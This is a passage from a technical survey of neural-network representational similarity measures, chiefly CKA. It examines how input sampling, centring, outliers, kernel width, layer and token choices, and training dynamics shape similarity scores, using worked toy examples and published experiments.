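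CKA(K, H) = Σᵢ λᵢ / ( √(n−1) √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) ) = √( PR / (n−1) ),

where PR is the participation ratio, (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ². This is an effective number of dimensions. It equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and it is close to 1 if a single direction dominates.

For A, the participation ratio is 21²/273, or about 1.62, so its CKA with equal weighting is √(1.62/3) = 0.734. B and C have the same eigenvalues in a different order, so they also get 0.734. This value measures how unequal a network's weights are, but not which features it weights most. The CKA between A and C, for example, is only 0.176.

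A low value can come from uneven strengths or from missing directions. A has all three directions that are possible with four centred photographs, so its value is below 1 only because their strengths are uneven. D scores 0.577 because it lacks two of them, which amounts to giving them zero weight.

Most layers are far from weighting all directions equally, if only because they have too few neurons to cover every direction. The participation ratio can't exceed the number of neurons, so on 10,000 inputs, a layer of 512 neurons can have a CKA with equal weighting of at most √(512/9,999), or about 0.23. If a few directions dominate and the participation ratio is 10, the value is about 0.03. When CKA compares two layers with such unequal weightings, the score depends mostly on whether they favour the same few directions.

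### The layer-matching test

The best-known argument for CKA's weighting is the layer-matching test from the previous section, in which linear CKA matched 99.3% of the layers and CCA failed. The test used ten-layer image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Kornblith and colleagues left out the final layer, which produces the category scores.

The measures with weightings between those of CCA and CKA also did much worse than CKA. Linear regression matched 45.4% of the layers, SVCCA at most 15.1%, and PWCCA 11.1%, which is no better than guessing. Kornblith and colleagues tried several other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

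Much of CKA's success came from dividing by the lengths of the two tables, which stops layers with large activations from scoring highly with everything. Without this division, CKA's numerator matched only 22.2%, even though it weights pairs of directions by variance in both networks exactly as CKA does.

On the translation models, which have layers of equal width, every measure did far better than the roughly 8% expected from guessing among twelve layers. PWCCA matched between 87.0% and 96.1% of layers correctly, depending on where in the layer the activations came from, and beat linear CKA at three of the four places. The case for CKA's weights is therefore much weaker on these models than on the image classifiers.

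Kornblith and colleagues also found that the image classifiers shared only about ten directions in the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the same as the number of categories. These were mostly the strongest directions. CKA can therefore match layers very reliably even though it reflects little about most of their directions.

The test also relies on the assumption that corresponding layers should be the most similar. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, point out that tests of this kind are only as good as the assumption that the representations group as expected. The assumption is plausible for networks that differ only in their random initialization. But if one network carried out a step a layer earlier than another, a measure that correctly detected this would score lower.

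A measure can also pass the layer-matching test without weighting features sensibly. If each layer had a distinct total variance that was the same in every copy of the network, a measure that compared only total variance would match the layers perfectly.

Ding and colleagues ran a stricter version on BERT, comparing each layer with the corresponding layer in another copy and with the other layers in its own copy. By PWCCA, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own copy. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than to layers three steps away in the same copy, while Procrustes required a gap of four or five. Ding and colleagues first treated PWCCA's result as a failure, but they add that different random starts sometimes change how much information a linear readout can extract. A measure that detected this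 real difference would do worse on the test.

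## Choices made before the formula: inputs, centring, kernel and layer

CKA, CCA and Procrustes similarity all compare two activation matrices. To produce these matrices, a researcher has to choose the inputs, the layer and, in a language model, the tokens, and may also rescale the activations. Each choice gives some features more weight than others and can change a score as much as switching to another measure.

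### The sample of inputs

So far, the four small networks have each been given one photograph of every kind. Suppose they are given twenty photographs instead: nine indoor cats, one outdoor cat, one indoor dog and nine outdoor dogs. The networks themselves don't change, but the CKA of A and C rises from 0.176 to 0.555. Most of the cats are now indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so A's strong neuron for species and C's neuron for location arrange the photographs in much the same way. Eighteen of the twenty photographs also fall on the same side of the third distinction, which C encodes most strongly, so it varies much less than before. If the sample contained only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, only one distinction would remain, and the CKA of any two of the four networks would be 1.

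Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, write this dependence into the definition. They treat the numerator of CKA as an estimate of the average of

k̄(u, u′) × h̄(u, u′)

over pairs of inputs u and u′ from a distribution P, where k̄ and h̄ are the centred inner products in the two networks. The centring also uses averages over P. Two networks therefore have one CKA for photographs of pets and another for X-rays, and neither is more correct than the other.

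Inputs in the same sample can also affect CKA unequally. If one input's centred activation vector is ten times as long as another's, its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix is 100 times as large. CKA sums the squares of the entries to compute the matrix's Frobenius norm, and the first input's diagonal entry contributes 10,000 times as much to that sum.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, used CKA to compare the layers within very deep or wide image classifiers and found long runs of consecutive layers that looked almost identical. In these blocks, a single principal direction carried most of the variance. Networks that differed only in their random initialization all had such blocks, but the blocks differed greatly between networks.

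A small group of test images caused the block. Most images lay close to the middle along the strongest direction, but a few were orders of magnitude further out than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white image had much less effect. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the block in all three networks that Nguyen and colleagues examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

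The layers in a block share a strong signal about background colour, so their high CKA scores reflect a real similarity. But the network may perform just as well without this signal. Nguyen and colleagues trained other networks with a penalty whenever the first principal direction accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy didn't fall. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, it was 94.4%, compared with 94.3% under ordinary training. The researchers caution that the penalty may have had other effects.

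The best reason for choosing a sample is that it resembles the inputs the conclusion is about. For example, the refusal directions that Armstrong and colleagues studied carried over between models much better once the prompts included some harmful ones. If nothing in a sample provokes a refusal, the activations presumably vary little along the refusal direction, so CKA gives that direction little weight.

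### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks may represent the same inputs as similar simply because the inputs themselves are similar. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, an early layer will usually give them similar activations, whatever its weights are. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two scrambled copies of a trained image classifier by adding random noise to every parameter. On 20 images, the first layers of the scrambled copies had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on images of the kind used in the test had a CKA of only 0.95.

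Their remedy is to compute a Gram matrix K⁰ from the raw pixels and subtract it from each network's Gram matrix K:

dK = K − αK⁰.

α is chosen separately for each network to minimise the sum of the squared entries of dK. Any negative eigenvalues are then removed, and CKA is computed as usual. With this procedure, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, a much more sensible order.

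In a larger test, Cui and colleagues counted how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than pairs of scrambled networks. In the fourth of eight groups of layers, all 50 pairs did on the corrected measure. On ordinary CKA, either none or 14 did, depending on the scrambling method. In the last two groups, no pairs did on either measure.

The correction gives zero weight to the pattern of pixel similarity. This makes sense if the question is what training has added. But two networks may both preserve pixel similarity because it helps with their task, and the correction then discards something they share. It also assumes that pixel similarity is simply added to whatever the network contributes, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in deeper layers.

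### Inputs with a symmetry

The choice of inputs can also make equivalent networks look different, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. In their simplest example, the input is a direction on a circle, and four neurons have preferred directions 90° apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if that cosine is negative. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle φ gives another network. If all input directions are equally common, no value of φ is better than any other, and a linear readout can recover the input direction whatever φ is.

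Suppose we compare two such networks using north, south, east and west as inputs. The inner product between neighbouring directions is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when φ is 45°. The CKA between the network with φ = 0° and the one with φ = 45° is only 0.816, even though both perform the task equally well.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. Training left each network with its own value of φ, which had no clear relation to how well the network reconstructed the images (correlation 0.03). But the CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference between their values of φ grew (correlation −0.91). The correction by Cui and colleagues cannot in general remove this effect. In the circle example, adding neurons reduces the effect if each neuron still responds to the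 same range of directions. However, training sometimes made many neurons line up in four directions, which brought the effect back.

The difference in φ is irrelevant only for tasks that treat all directions alike. For example, a linear readout can easily separate north and south from east and west at 0°, but no linear readout can do so at 45°. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth therefore say that sensitivity to φ can be desirable or undesirable, depending on the scientific question. Removing this sensitivity requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and nobody has a complete list of symmetries for natural images or text.

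### Subtracting the mean

Centring gives zero weight to whatever all the inputs in the sample have in common. This is reasonable because if every input's activations shift by the same vector, the next layer can cancel the shift by adjusting its constant terms.

Centring can leave nothing to compare. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses CKA to decide which layers of a language model to fine-tune, treating a layer as important if its output differs a lot from its input. The measurements come from a special marker at the start of each text. When this marker enters the first layer, its activations are the same for every text, so centring turns them all into zeros. The CKA came out near zero, which made the first layer look extremely important, but fine-tuning that layer or leaving it out changed the results by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

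Leaving the mean in causes the opposite problem. Researchers often average the activations of all the tokens in a text and then take the cosine between the averages for two texts. In language models, the activations of different tokens tend to share a large common component, and averaging preserves this component while the rest partly cancels out. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that for unrelated texts of m and n tokens the cosine is about

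1 / ( √(1 + ρ/m) × √(1 + ρ/n) ),

where ρ is the typical squared length of the rest divided by that of the common component. With ρ = 41, the value in their simulation, two unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.71 if each has 100 tokens and 0.88 if each has 300.

Mitra and Kumar tested this on a claim that code models represent other programming languages as close to Python. In CodeLlama-7B, the relative length of the programs explained 72% of the variation in cosine similarity to Python. With CKA on tokens the programs shared, length and two other properties together explained only 13%, and the effect of length reversed. This is strong evidence against the cosine scores, but it doesn't show how much centring contributed, because the CKA comparison also used different tokens and dropped the averaging. CKA is not invariant to invertible linear transformations, as its score of 0.176 for A and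 C shows, although Mitra and Kumar partly credit such an invariance for their result.

### Outlier neurons and rescaling

A few neurons can dominate a score even without a large mean. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to three "rogue" dimensions often dominated cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2. More recent models vary widely. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in the middle layers of models like it, one or two principal directions explain 50% to 90% of the variance. In Llama-3-8B, activations reach only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of directions to explain as much variance. When one or two directions dominate each of two layers, the CKA between the layers depends mostly on those directions.

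*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) shows how a single neuron can make a similarity score misleading. For each of four languages, it finds the direction in activation space that separates negated sentences from affirmative ones. In Gemma-3-4B, the average cosine between the four directions was 0.960, but one neuron accounted for about nine tenths of each direction's squared length. Setting that neuron to zero reduced the average to 0.643. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, where the outlier neuron's share of the squared length varied widely between languages, the same step raised the average from 0.540 to 0.642. In the Qwen and Llama models, it made almost no difference.

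Adding one of these directions to a model's activations can make it insert or drop a "not" in its translation. Removing the outlier neuron from the directions changed the success rate in Gemma-3-4B by only 0.4 percentage points on average, so the score of 0.960 mostly reflected a neuron that had almost no effect on negation.

Every remedy for outliers is itself a weighting. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five neurons with the highest variance before computing CKA, citing work by Davari and colleagues on CKA's sensitivity to outliers. This gives those neurons a weight of zero, and the choice of five seems arbitrary. Timkey and van Schijndel instead standardise the activations, which gives every neuron the same variance. In network A this is the same as whitening, because each principal direction is a single neuron. In most networks standardising differs from whitening, and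 its result depends on how the activity happens to be divided among the neurons.

Another option is to scale every input's activation vector to length one, so that inputs with very large activations no longer dominate. There is good reason to ignore length in many language models, because they rescale each token's activations in a similar way before each processing step, so the original length doesn't affect what that step computes. But scaling doesn't remove the influence of outliers entirely. When Nguyen and colleagues used cosines in place of inner products, the dominant images were still similar to each other but not to the rest. And if a vector is long because of one huge activation, dividing by its length shrinks all its other activations almost to nothing.

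### The width of the kernel

Linear CKA compares tables of inner products. A common alternative, the RBF kernel, replaces each inner product with

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two inputs and σ is the kernel's width. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that multiplying all activations by the same number has no effect. If the fraction is 0.2, two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.000004, and two inputs at half that distance have a similarity of 0.04. If it is 0.8, the similarities are 0.46 and 0.82. A narrow kernel therefore registers only the closest pairs, while a wide one also registers how far apart the more distant pairs are.

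For the original four photographs, the CKA between A and C is 0.999 with a fraction of 0.2 and 0.355 with a fraction of 0.8. As the kernel gets wider, the score approaches the linear value of 0.176. With a fraction of 0.2, no two photographs are close enough to count as similar, so both kernel matrices are almost the identity matrix. After centring, they are almost H, the matrix that Watanabe's complete list of features produces. A kernel that is too narrow therefore makes all networks look alike, because it treats all inputs as equally dissimilar.

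In the layer-matching test on image classifiers, CKA with an RBF kernel matched 80.6% of the layers when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance between examples, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. Linear CKA also matched 99.3%. This is a reason to avoid very narrow kernels for matching layers, but small distances matter most for some other purposes, such as checking whether two networks would retrieve the same near-duplicates of an image.

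Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. But Nguyen and colleagues got clearly different maps from different kernels in large networks with dominant images, and the differences shrank considerably when they left those images out. Disagreement between kernels can therefore be a sign that a few inputs dominate.

### Layers, tokens and pooling

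Claims about similarity usually concern whole models, but a measure compares one set of activations with another. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records activations at eleven places in every layer of a language model, so there are 352 representations to choose from in a model with 32 layers.

Averaging over all layers avoids having to choose one. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computes CKA for every pair of layers from two models and takes the mean. This gives a comparison between an early and a late layer as much weight as one between two early layers. If a model had just two layers, with the activations of A and C, its average similarity to itself would be only 0.588. A high average may therefore mean that the layers within each model are all alike. Still, the trends in that study also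 held with a second way of combining layers and with four variants of CKA, which makes them more credible. Using the best-matching pair of layers instead favours models with more layers, because they have more pairs that could score highly.

*Convergence Without Understanding* instead reports results for early and late layers separately. It divides them at the layer where a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, first predicts better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct. Separate results are easier to interpret than an overall average, though the boundary depends on how good the probe is. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, which is sensible for models that read from left to right because only that token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

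The first token is often a bad choice because in many language models it has enormous activations that hardly depend on the text. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1 for almost any two words, and so excluded the first token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that three Gemma models had such activations only if the text began with the usual start marker. *OrthoRank* (2025) shows that the first token's activations stay much the same even between distant layers, while those of other tokens change more, so including the first token can also make layers look too similar.

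Even with the first token excluded, Cárdenas Piepereit measured a middle-layer CKA of about 0.01 between two trained models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, but 0.81 to 0.82 between untrained versions of them. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this difference to outlier neurons in the trained models, which could well explain the low score. The high score may have a different cause. The comparison used only a few dozen words, and a network with random weights tends to place different words almost at right angles to each other. Both centred Gram matrices would then be close to H, as with a kernel that is too narrow. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap fits this explanation, because it was only 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained pair and 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained one.

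Averaging over tokens gives each text one row in the activation matrix, while keeping every token gives long texts more rows and so more weight. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) tests both options when using CKA to decide which layers to merge to compress a model, then measures perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Averaging worked better for Qwen2.5-7B (26.65 against 36.83) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (35.25 against 41.20), but keeping every token worked better for Mistral-7B (29.86 against 32.16). In Mistral, 5% of the token positions held 68.4% of the variance across positions, compared with about 15% in the other two models, and averaging blurs such differences between positions. Neither option is best for every model, but the difference in perplexity was a reason to prefer one for each model tested.

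The table below lists a simple check for each choice.

| Choice | What it weights | How to test a result's dependence on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of inputs | Distinctions that vary a lot in the sample, and inputs with large activations | Use a second sample; leave out the 1% and then the 10% most dominant inputs |
| Correcting for input similarity | Gives zero weight to similarity already present in the inputs | Compute the score with and without the correction, and for untrained networks |
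| Inputs with a symmetry | How each network's neurons happen to line up with the chosen inputs | Rotate or shift the inputs for one network only |
| Centring | Gives zero weight to what all inputs share | Check how much variance is left after centring |
| Rescaling | Outlier neurons or inputs against all the others | Remove the strongest neuron, then the strongest five |
| Kernel width | Small distances against large ones | Try several widths and the linear kernel |
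| Layer | One stage of processing against the others | Show the scores for all pairs of layers |
| Token and pooling | Particular positions, or long texts against short ones | Exclude the first token; compare the last token, the average and all tokens |

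## Does high variance mark what a network uses?

These checks can show how much a score depends on a choice, but they don't justify CKA's central rule, which weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances. The variances are properties of the two networks, so the weights aren't random, but a layer has many measurable properties and there has to be a reason to prefer this one. The obvious reason would be that a network relies most on the directions along which its activations vary most. We can test this, because a network uses a direction if shifting the activations along it changes the output.

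### Scale, rotation and gradient descent

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this process treats high-variance and low-variance directions in a representation differently, so a similarity measure should too.

Suppose a linear readout of network A starts with all its weights at zero and learns some target by reducing half the mean squared error. If the steps are small, the share of a distinction that it has learned after training time t (the number of steps times their size) is

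1 − e^(−vt),

where v is the variance of that distinction. In A the variances are 4 for species, 1 for location and 0.25 for the third distinction. At t = 1 the readout has therefore learned 98% of what it needs about species, 63% about location and 22% about the third distinction. In C the figures for species and the third distinction are the other way round. Both readouts would learn everything eventually, but if training stops early, A's readout is good at telling cats from dogs and C's isn't.

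Rotating A's activations beforehand makes no difference, because at every step the readout's predictions depend on the activations only through the Gram matrix, the table that CKA compares. Kornblith and colleagues make a similar point about whole networks. If the initial weights come from a distribution that is the same after any rotation, such as independent draws from a normal distribution, then a fixed rotation of a layer's activations leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, but an arbitrary stretching does not.

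This is a strong argument for comparing Gram matrices when the question is about learning, and it counts against CCA. But it doesn't favor CKA over Procrustes similarity, which also ignores rotations and responds to scale but gives weak directions far more influence. The argument is also weaker for Adam, which is used to train many language models, because Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight and a rotation mixes the weights together.

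Kornblith and colleagues also observe that large principal directions recur across runs. They coloured the CIFAR-10 test images by their positions along the first two principal directions of a layer in one network. When they plotted the same images along the first two principal directions of that layer in a network with a different random start, the colours formed a similar arrangement. Distances between images depend mostly on the large directions, so the distances are also similar across runs. Such distances have practical uses too, for example in programs that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting.

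High-variance directions that recur across training runs can't be accidents of random initialization, but they don't always recur. In the very deep or wide classifiers with dominant images, the strongest direction differed greatly between runs, and networks trained to suppress it were just as accurate.

### How much of the variance is luck

The smallest example is a network with one hidden neuron. It multiplies an input by e to get the activation, then multiplies the activation by w to reconstruct the input. The reconstruction is exact whenever ew = 1. If e is 1, the activation has the same variance as the input. If e is 10, it has 100 times as much, but the network's output is the same.

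Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove what settles the matter in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them using only weighted sums. Their Theorem 2 concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small. For the network with one neuron, gradient flow never changes the difference e² − w². If the random start sets this difference to λ, then e² ends at

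(λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2.

This is 2 when λ = 1.5 and 1/2 when λ = −1.5. Two runs that reconstruct their inputs equally well can therefore differ fourfold in activation variance solely because they were initialized differently.

In larger autoencoders, the eigenvalues of a matrix replace λ, and each one determines how much the encoder stretches some direction. Two runs with independent random starts almost surely end with a CKA below 1, and more data doesn't remove the difference. If the runs share their training data, their hidden layers span the same space, so CCA would show no difference between them. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, makes the stretching the same in every run. So does tying the weights, which means using the same weights for compression and reconstruction.

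Shi and colleagues trained such autoencoders and counted a pair of runs as matching if their CKA was at least 0.99. Without weight decay or tied weights, 0 of 48 pairs matched at any finite sample size, and 0 of 500 matched in the limit of unlimited data. The encoders increased the variance along their most favoured direction about 4.66 times as much as along their least favoured one, close to the predicted 4.67. With weight decay, this ratio was 1.033, and runs matched reliably with at least 4,096 training examples. Runs also matched reliably with tied weights or very small initial weights.

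The researchers recorded predictions in advance for trained image networks, which don't meet the theorem's conditions, and several were wrong. The networks were trained on CIFAR-5m, a much larger collection in the style of CIFAR-10, and the researchers compared the nine numbers that fed each network's final linear step. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances and on nearest neighbours, as expected. But all 96 pairs also agreed on nearest neighbours without weight decay, where the researchers had predicted that nearest neighbours would be unreliable. They had also expected starting from small weights to work almost as well as weight decay, but it fell short of weight decay when training used momentum (a common method that carries over part of each previous step).

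Agreement was higher than predicted in one case and lower in another. The theorem seems to describe a real mechanism, since part of the disagreement between the image networks did come from their random starts in the way it describes. But we can't yet use it to work out how much of the variance in an ordinary trained network is due to chance.

Even if every run produced the same variances, they might have little to do with what the network uses. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the connection for linear networks with one hidden layer. Of all the weights that solve a task, those with the smallest sum of squares give each hidden direction a variance of

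s × d,

where d is the variance of the matching direction in the inputs and s is the factor by which the network as a whole multiplies it. If the output doesn't depend on some input direction, s is zero and the direction vanishes from the hidden layer. High variance is then a fairly good mark of use.

A network might end up near such a solution because there the network tolerates noise in its weights. In the network with one neuron, small random errors in e and w add an expected error proportional to e² + w². This sum is 2 when both weights are 1, but 100.01 when e is 10 and w is 0.1, so the same noise adds about 50 times as much error in the second case. Braun and colleagues prove that tolerance of such noise selects solutions whose Gram matrix the task fully determines, whereas good performance on new data and tolerance of noise in the inputs do not.

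However, there is more than one such solution. The networks that best tolerate noise in their weights minimise the hidden activity plus the readout weights. Minimising all the weights gives the same result only if the inputs are whitened. Suppose the output depends equally on two uncorrelated input directions, and one has 16 times the variance of the other. The smallest weights give hidden variances in the ratio 16 to 1, while the most noise-tolerant weights give 4 to 1. Both solutions follow from the task, but the relative weight CKA gives the two directions would differ between them.

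### How little the outputs determine

Only a small fraction of the solutions to a task have small weights. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, laid out as a table, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network's prediction for each training image stayed the same. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce this network, but the example shows that a network's predictions don't determine its hidden activations.

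Less drastic changes preserve the output exactly. One can add a neuron with any incoming weights and no outgoing ones, and its activations may have enormous variance even though the network doesn't use them. One can also multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. When the researchers added noise to the weights, both kinds of altered network lost accuracy faster than the originals. This fits the result for linear networks and gives a reason to expect such lopsided solutions to be rarer in networks whose training favours robust weights.

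Identifiability theory studies how much a model's outputs determine about its insides. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, apply it to models that compute a vector f(x) for each input x and a vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is then proportional to

exp( f(x) · g(y) ).

GPT-2 is a model of this kind, where f(x) is the last representation of the text so far and y is a possible next token.

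Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, and the vectors in one of them span all the dimensions. A theorem by Roeder and others then implies that an invertible linear transformation turns one model's f into the other's. GPT-2 can easily meet the spanning condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

This theorem is a good reason to use CCA at the last layer, because two models with identical outputs must get a perfect CCA score. It doesn't justify CKA in the same way, because f can undergo any invertible transformation without changing the outputs, as long as g undergoes the matching inverse. These transformations include the stretching that distinguishes A from C, and the CKA between A and C is 0.176.

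Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and the guarantee fails when the outputs are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues show this with a model that arranges inputs in clusters around the origin, one for each label. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, with each label's vector moved along with its cluster. Both models give the right label the highest probability, and that probability approaches 1 as the label vectors get longer. The order of the clusters then affects only the tiny probabilities of the wrong labels.

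They measured the difference between the outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. As they lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation stayed at 0.001 or less. Two models can therefore produce nearly identical outputs while their representations have almost no similarity, even as measured by CCA.

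Something like this happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with a final representation of only two dimensions. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The test losses were 1.18 and 1.19, but the average CCA correlation between the representations was only 0.55. This shows that networks can perform about equally well with different representations. It doesn't show that networks with nearly equal outputs can have different representations, because the divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1.

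They also define a stricter distance between outputs that accounts for the probabilities of unlikely labels. If two models with M-dimensional representations are at most ε apart by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25 for two dimensions, or below 0.00065 for 768. The two image classifiers were 1.55 apart by this distance.

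In a simpler classification task, wider networks were closer to each other under this distance and also had more similar representations. The representations of larger models may therefore vary less than the theorem allows. But these results concern only the last representation, and identifying the earlier layers remains an open problem.

### Changing CKA while behaviour stays the same

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove how far CKA can fall when some of the inputs move together. Take a centred representation X, leave a share ρ of the inputs where they are, and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

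ρ/(1−ρ) × ‖m‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR.

Here m is the average activation vector of the inputs that were not shifted, the mean of ‖x‖² is over all inputs, and PR is the participation ratio of X. The formula follows from CKA's weights. The shift creates a direction that separates the two groups, and as the shift grows, this direction comes to account for nearly all the variance in the altered version. CKA then depends only on how much X varies between the same two groups.

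A single outlier is a special case because, after centring, shifting every input except one has the same effect as shifting that one the opposite way. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1−ρ) is 1/9,999. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the middle, the second factor is 1, and with a participation ratio of 25 the third is 5. As the outlier moves away, CKA therefore approaches 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have kept their positions relative to each other. In network A, moving one of the four photographs very far away would lower CKA only to 0.42.

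Moderate outliers lower CKA much less than the limit suggests. If the outlier in this example moves ten times the typical distance of an input from the middle, in a direction that the layer doesn't otherwise use, CKA is still 0.999. At 45 times that distance it is about 0.70, and at 100 times about 0.20. Davari and colleagues likewise needed very large shifts of a single image to lower the CKA of a real classifier's last hidden layer. But outliers of this size do occur. The dominant images in the previous section were orders of magnitude further out than the median.

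Moving a whole class of images lowers CKA much more easily. Davari and colleagues shifted one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to nearly 0, while the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. This score is badly misleading if only classification matters. But the shift did change the distances between that class and the others, so a lower score is right for someone who wants to know which images lie near each other.

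They also trained networks to have particular CKA scores. Starting from a classifier with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, they continued training it to reproduce its original outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA scores between layers. They could make all the layers look alike (85.5% accuracy) or as different as possible (85.4%). They also produced tables shaped like a Christmas tree (85.5%) and a carrot (85.7%). In wide networks, they replaced the characteristic blocks of similar layers with the pattern of a narrow network, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

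In the network whose layers all looked alike, training had moved the representations of some images of a single class far away from the rest. This is the kind of shift that the theorem describes, and it arose without anyone programming it.

These experiments show that accuracy hardly limits CKA scores. They don't show that scores from ordinary training are unreliable, because these networks were explicitly trained to change them. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts may never occur in many applications. They are more worried about downloaded models whose training only their makers controlled, and they recommend using several measures together.

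### Weak directions that carry information

A more direct test is to remove the weak directions and see what is lost. In the BERT experiment by Ding and colleagues, CKA detected the loss only when about 23 of the layer's 768 directions were left. The film-review classifier was then still right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest 3% of the directions preserved more than two fifths of the full layer's advantage over guessing. A strong direction seems to matter much more than a typical weak one, but a measure that nearly ignores the weak ones misses much of the information the classifier uses.

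Ding and colleagues also tested how well each measure tracks such losses. They deleted different numbers of directions from ten copies of BERT, which gave 140 versions of each layer they studied. They checked whether the versions that a measure placed further from the most accurate one were also less accurate. The rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA.

But when the versions differed in depth and random start, CKA did best, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two language tasks, against 0.76 and 0.83 for PWCCA. In another test, 100 copies of one model differed only in the randomness of their fine-tuning, and their accuracy on sentence pairs designed to expose a common shortcut ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. CKA tracked these differences least well, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. Weak directions therefore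 seem to matter more for some differences between networks than for others.

A classifier trained on a layer shows what information is available there, which may be more than the network uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann avoid this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by building tasks where they know what the network has to compute.

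In the basic experiment, each input is a list of 32 zeros and ones, and a small network is trained to output two features of it. The easy feature is the value of one entry, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other entries is odd. The features are statistically independent, and the trained network outputs both with perfect accuracy on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explains.

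*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. CKA squares this imbalance, so when it compares the network with itself, a direction with 50% of the variance counts 100 times as much as one with 5%, although the network has to output both features equally well.

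To test whether the network uses the hard feature, which it represents weakly, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without that feature. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference reversed the network's answer about the hard feature for every input, and it didn't affect answers about the easy feature unless the change was extremely large. The same method worked for the easy feature, but the hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations, so the output is more sensitive to movement along the direction with less variance.

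Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. For example, it can work out "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each method leaves different intermediate results in the activations. The researchers therefore also counted all the variance that depended in any way on the four relevant entries. When they used this count and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. So the 5% figure understates how much of the layer is involved in computing the hard feature.

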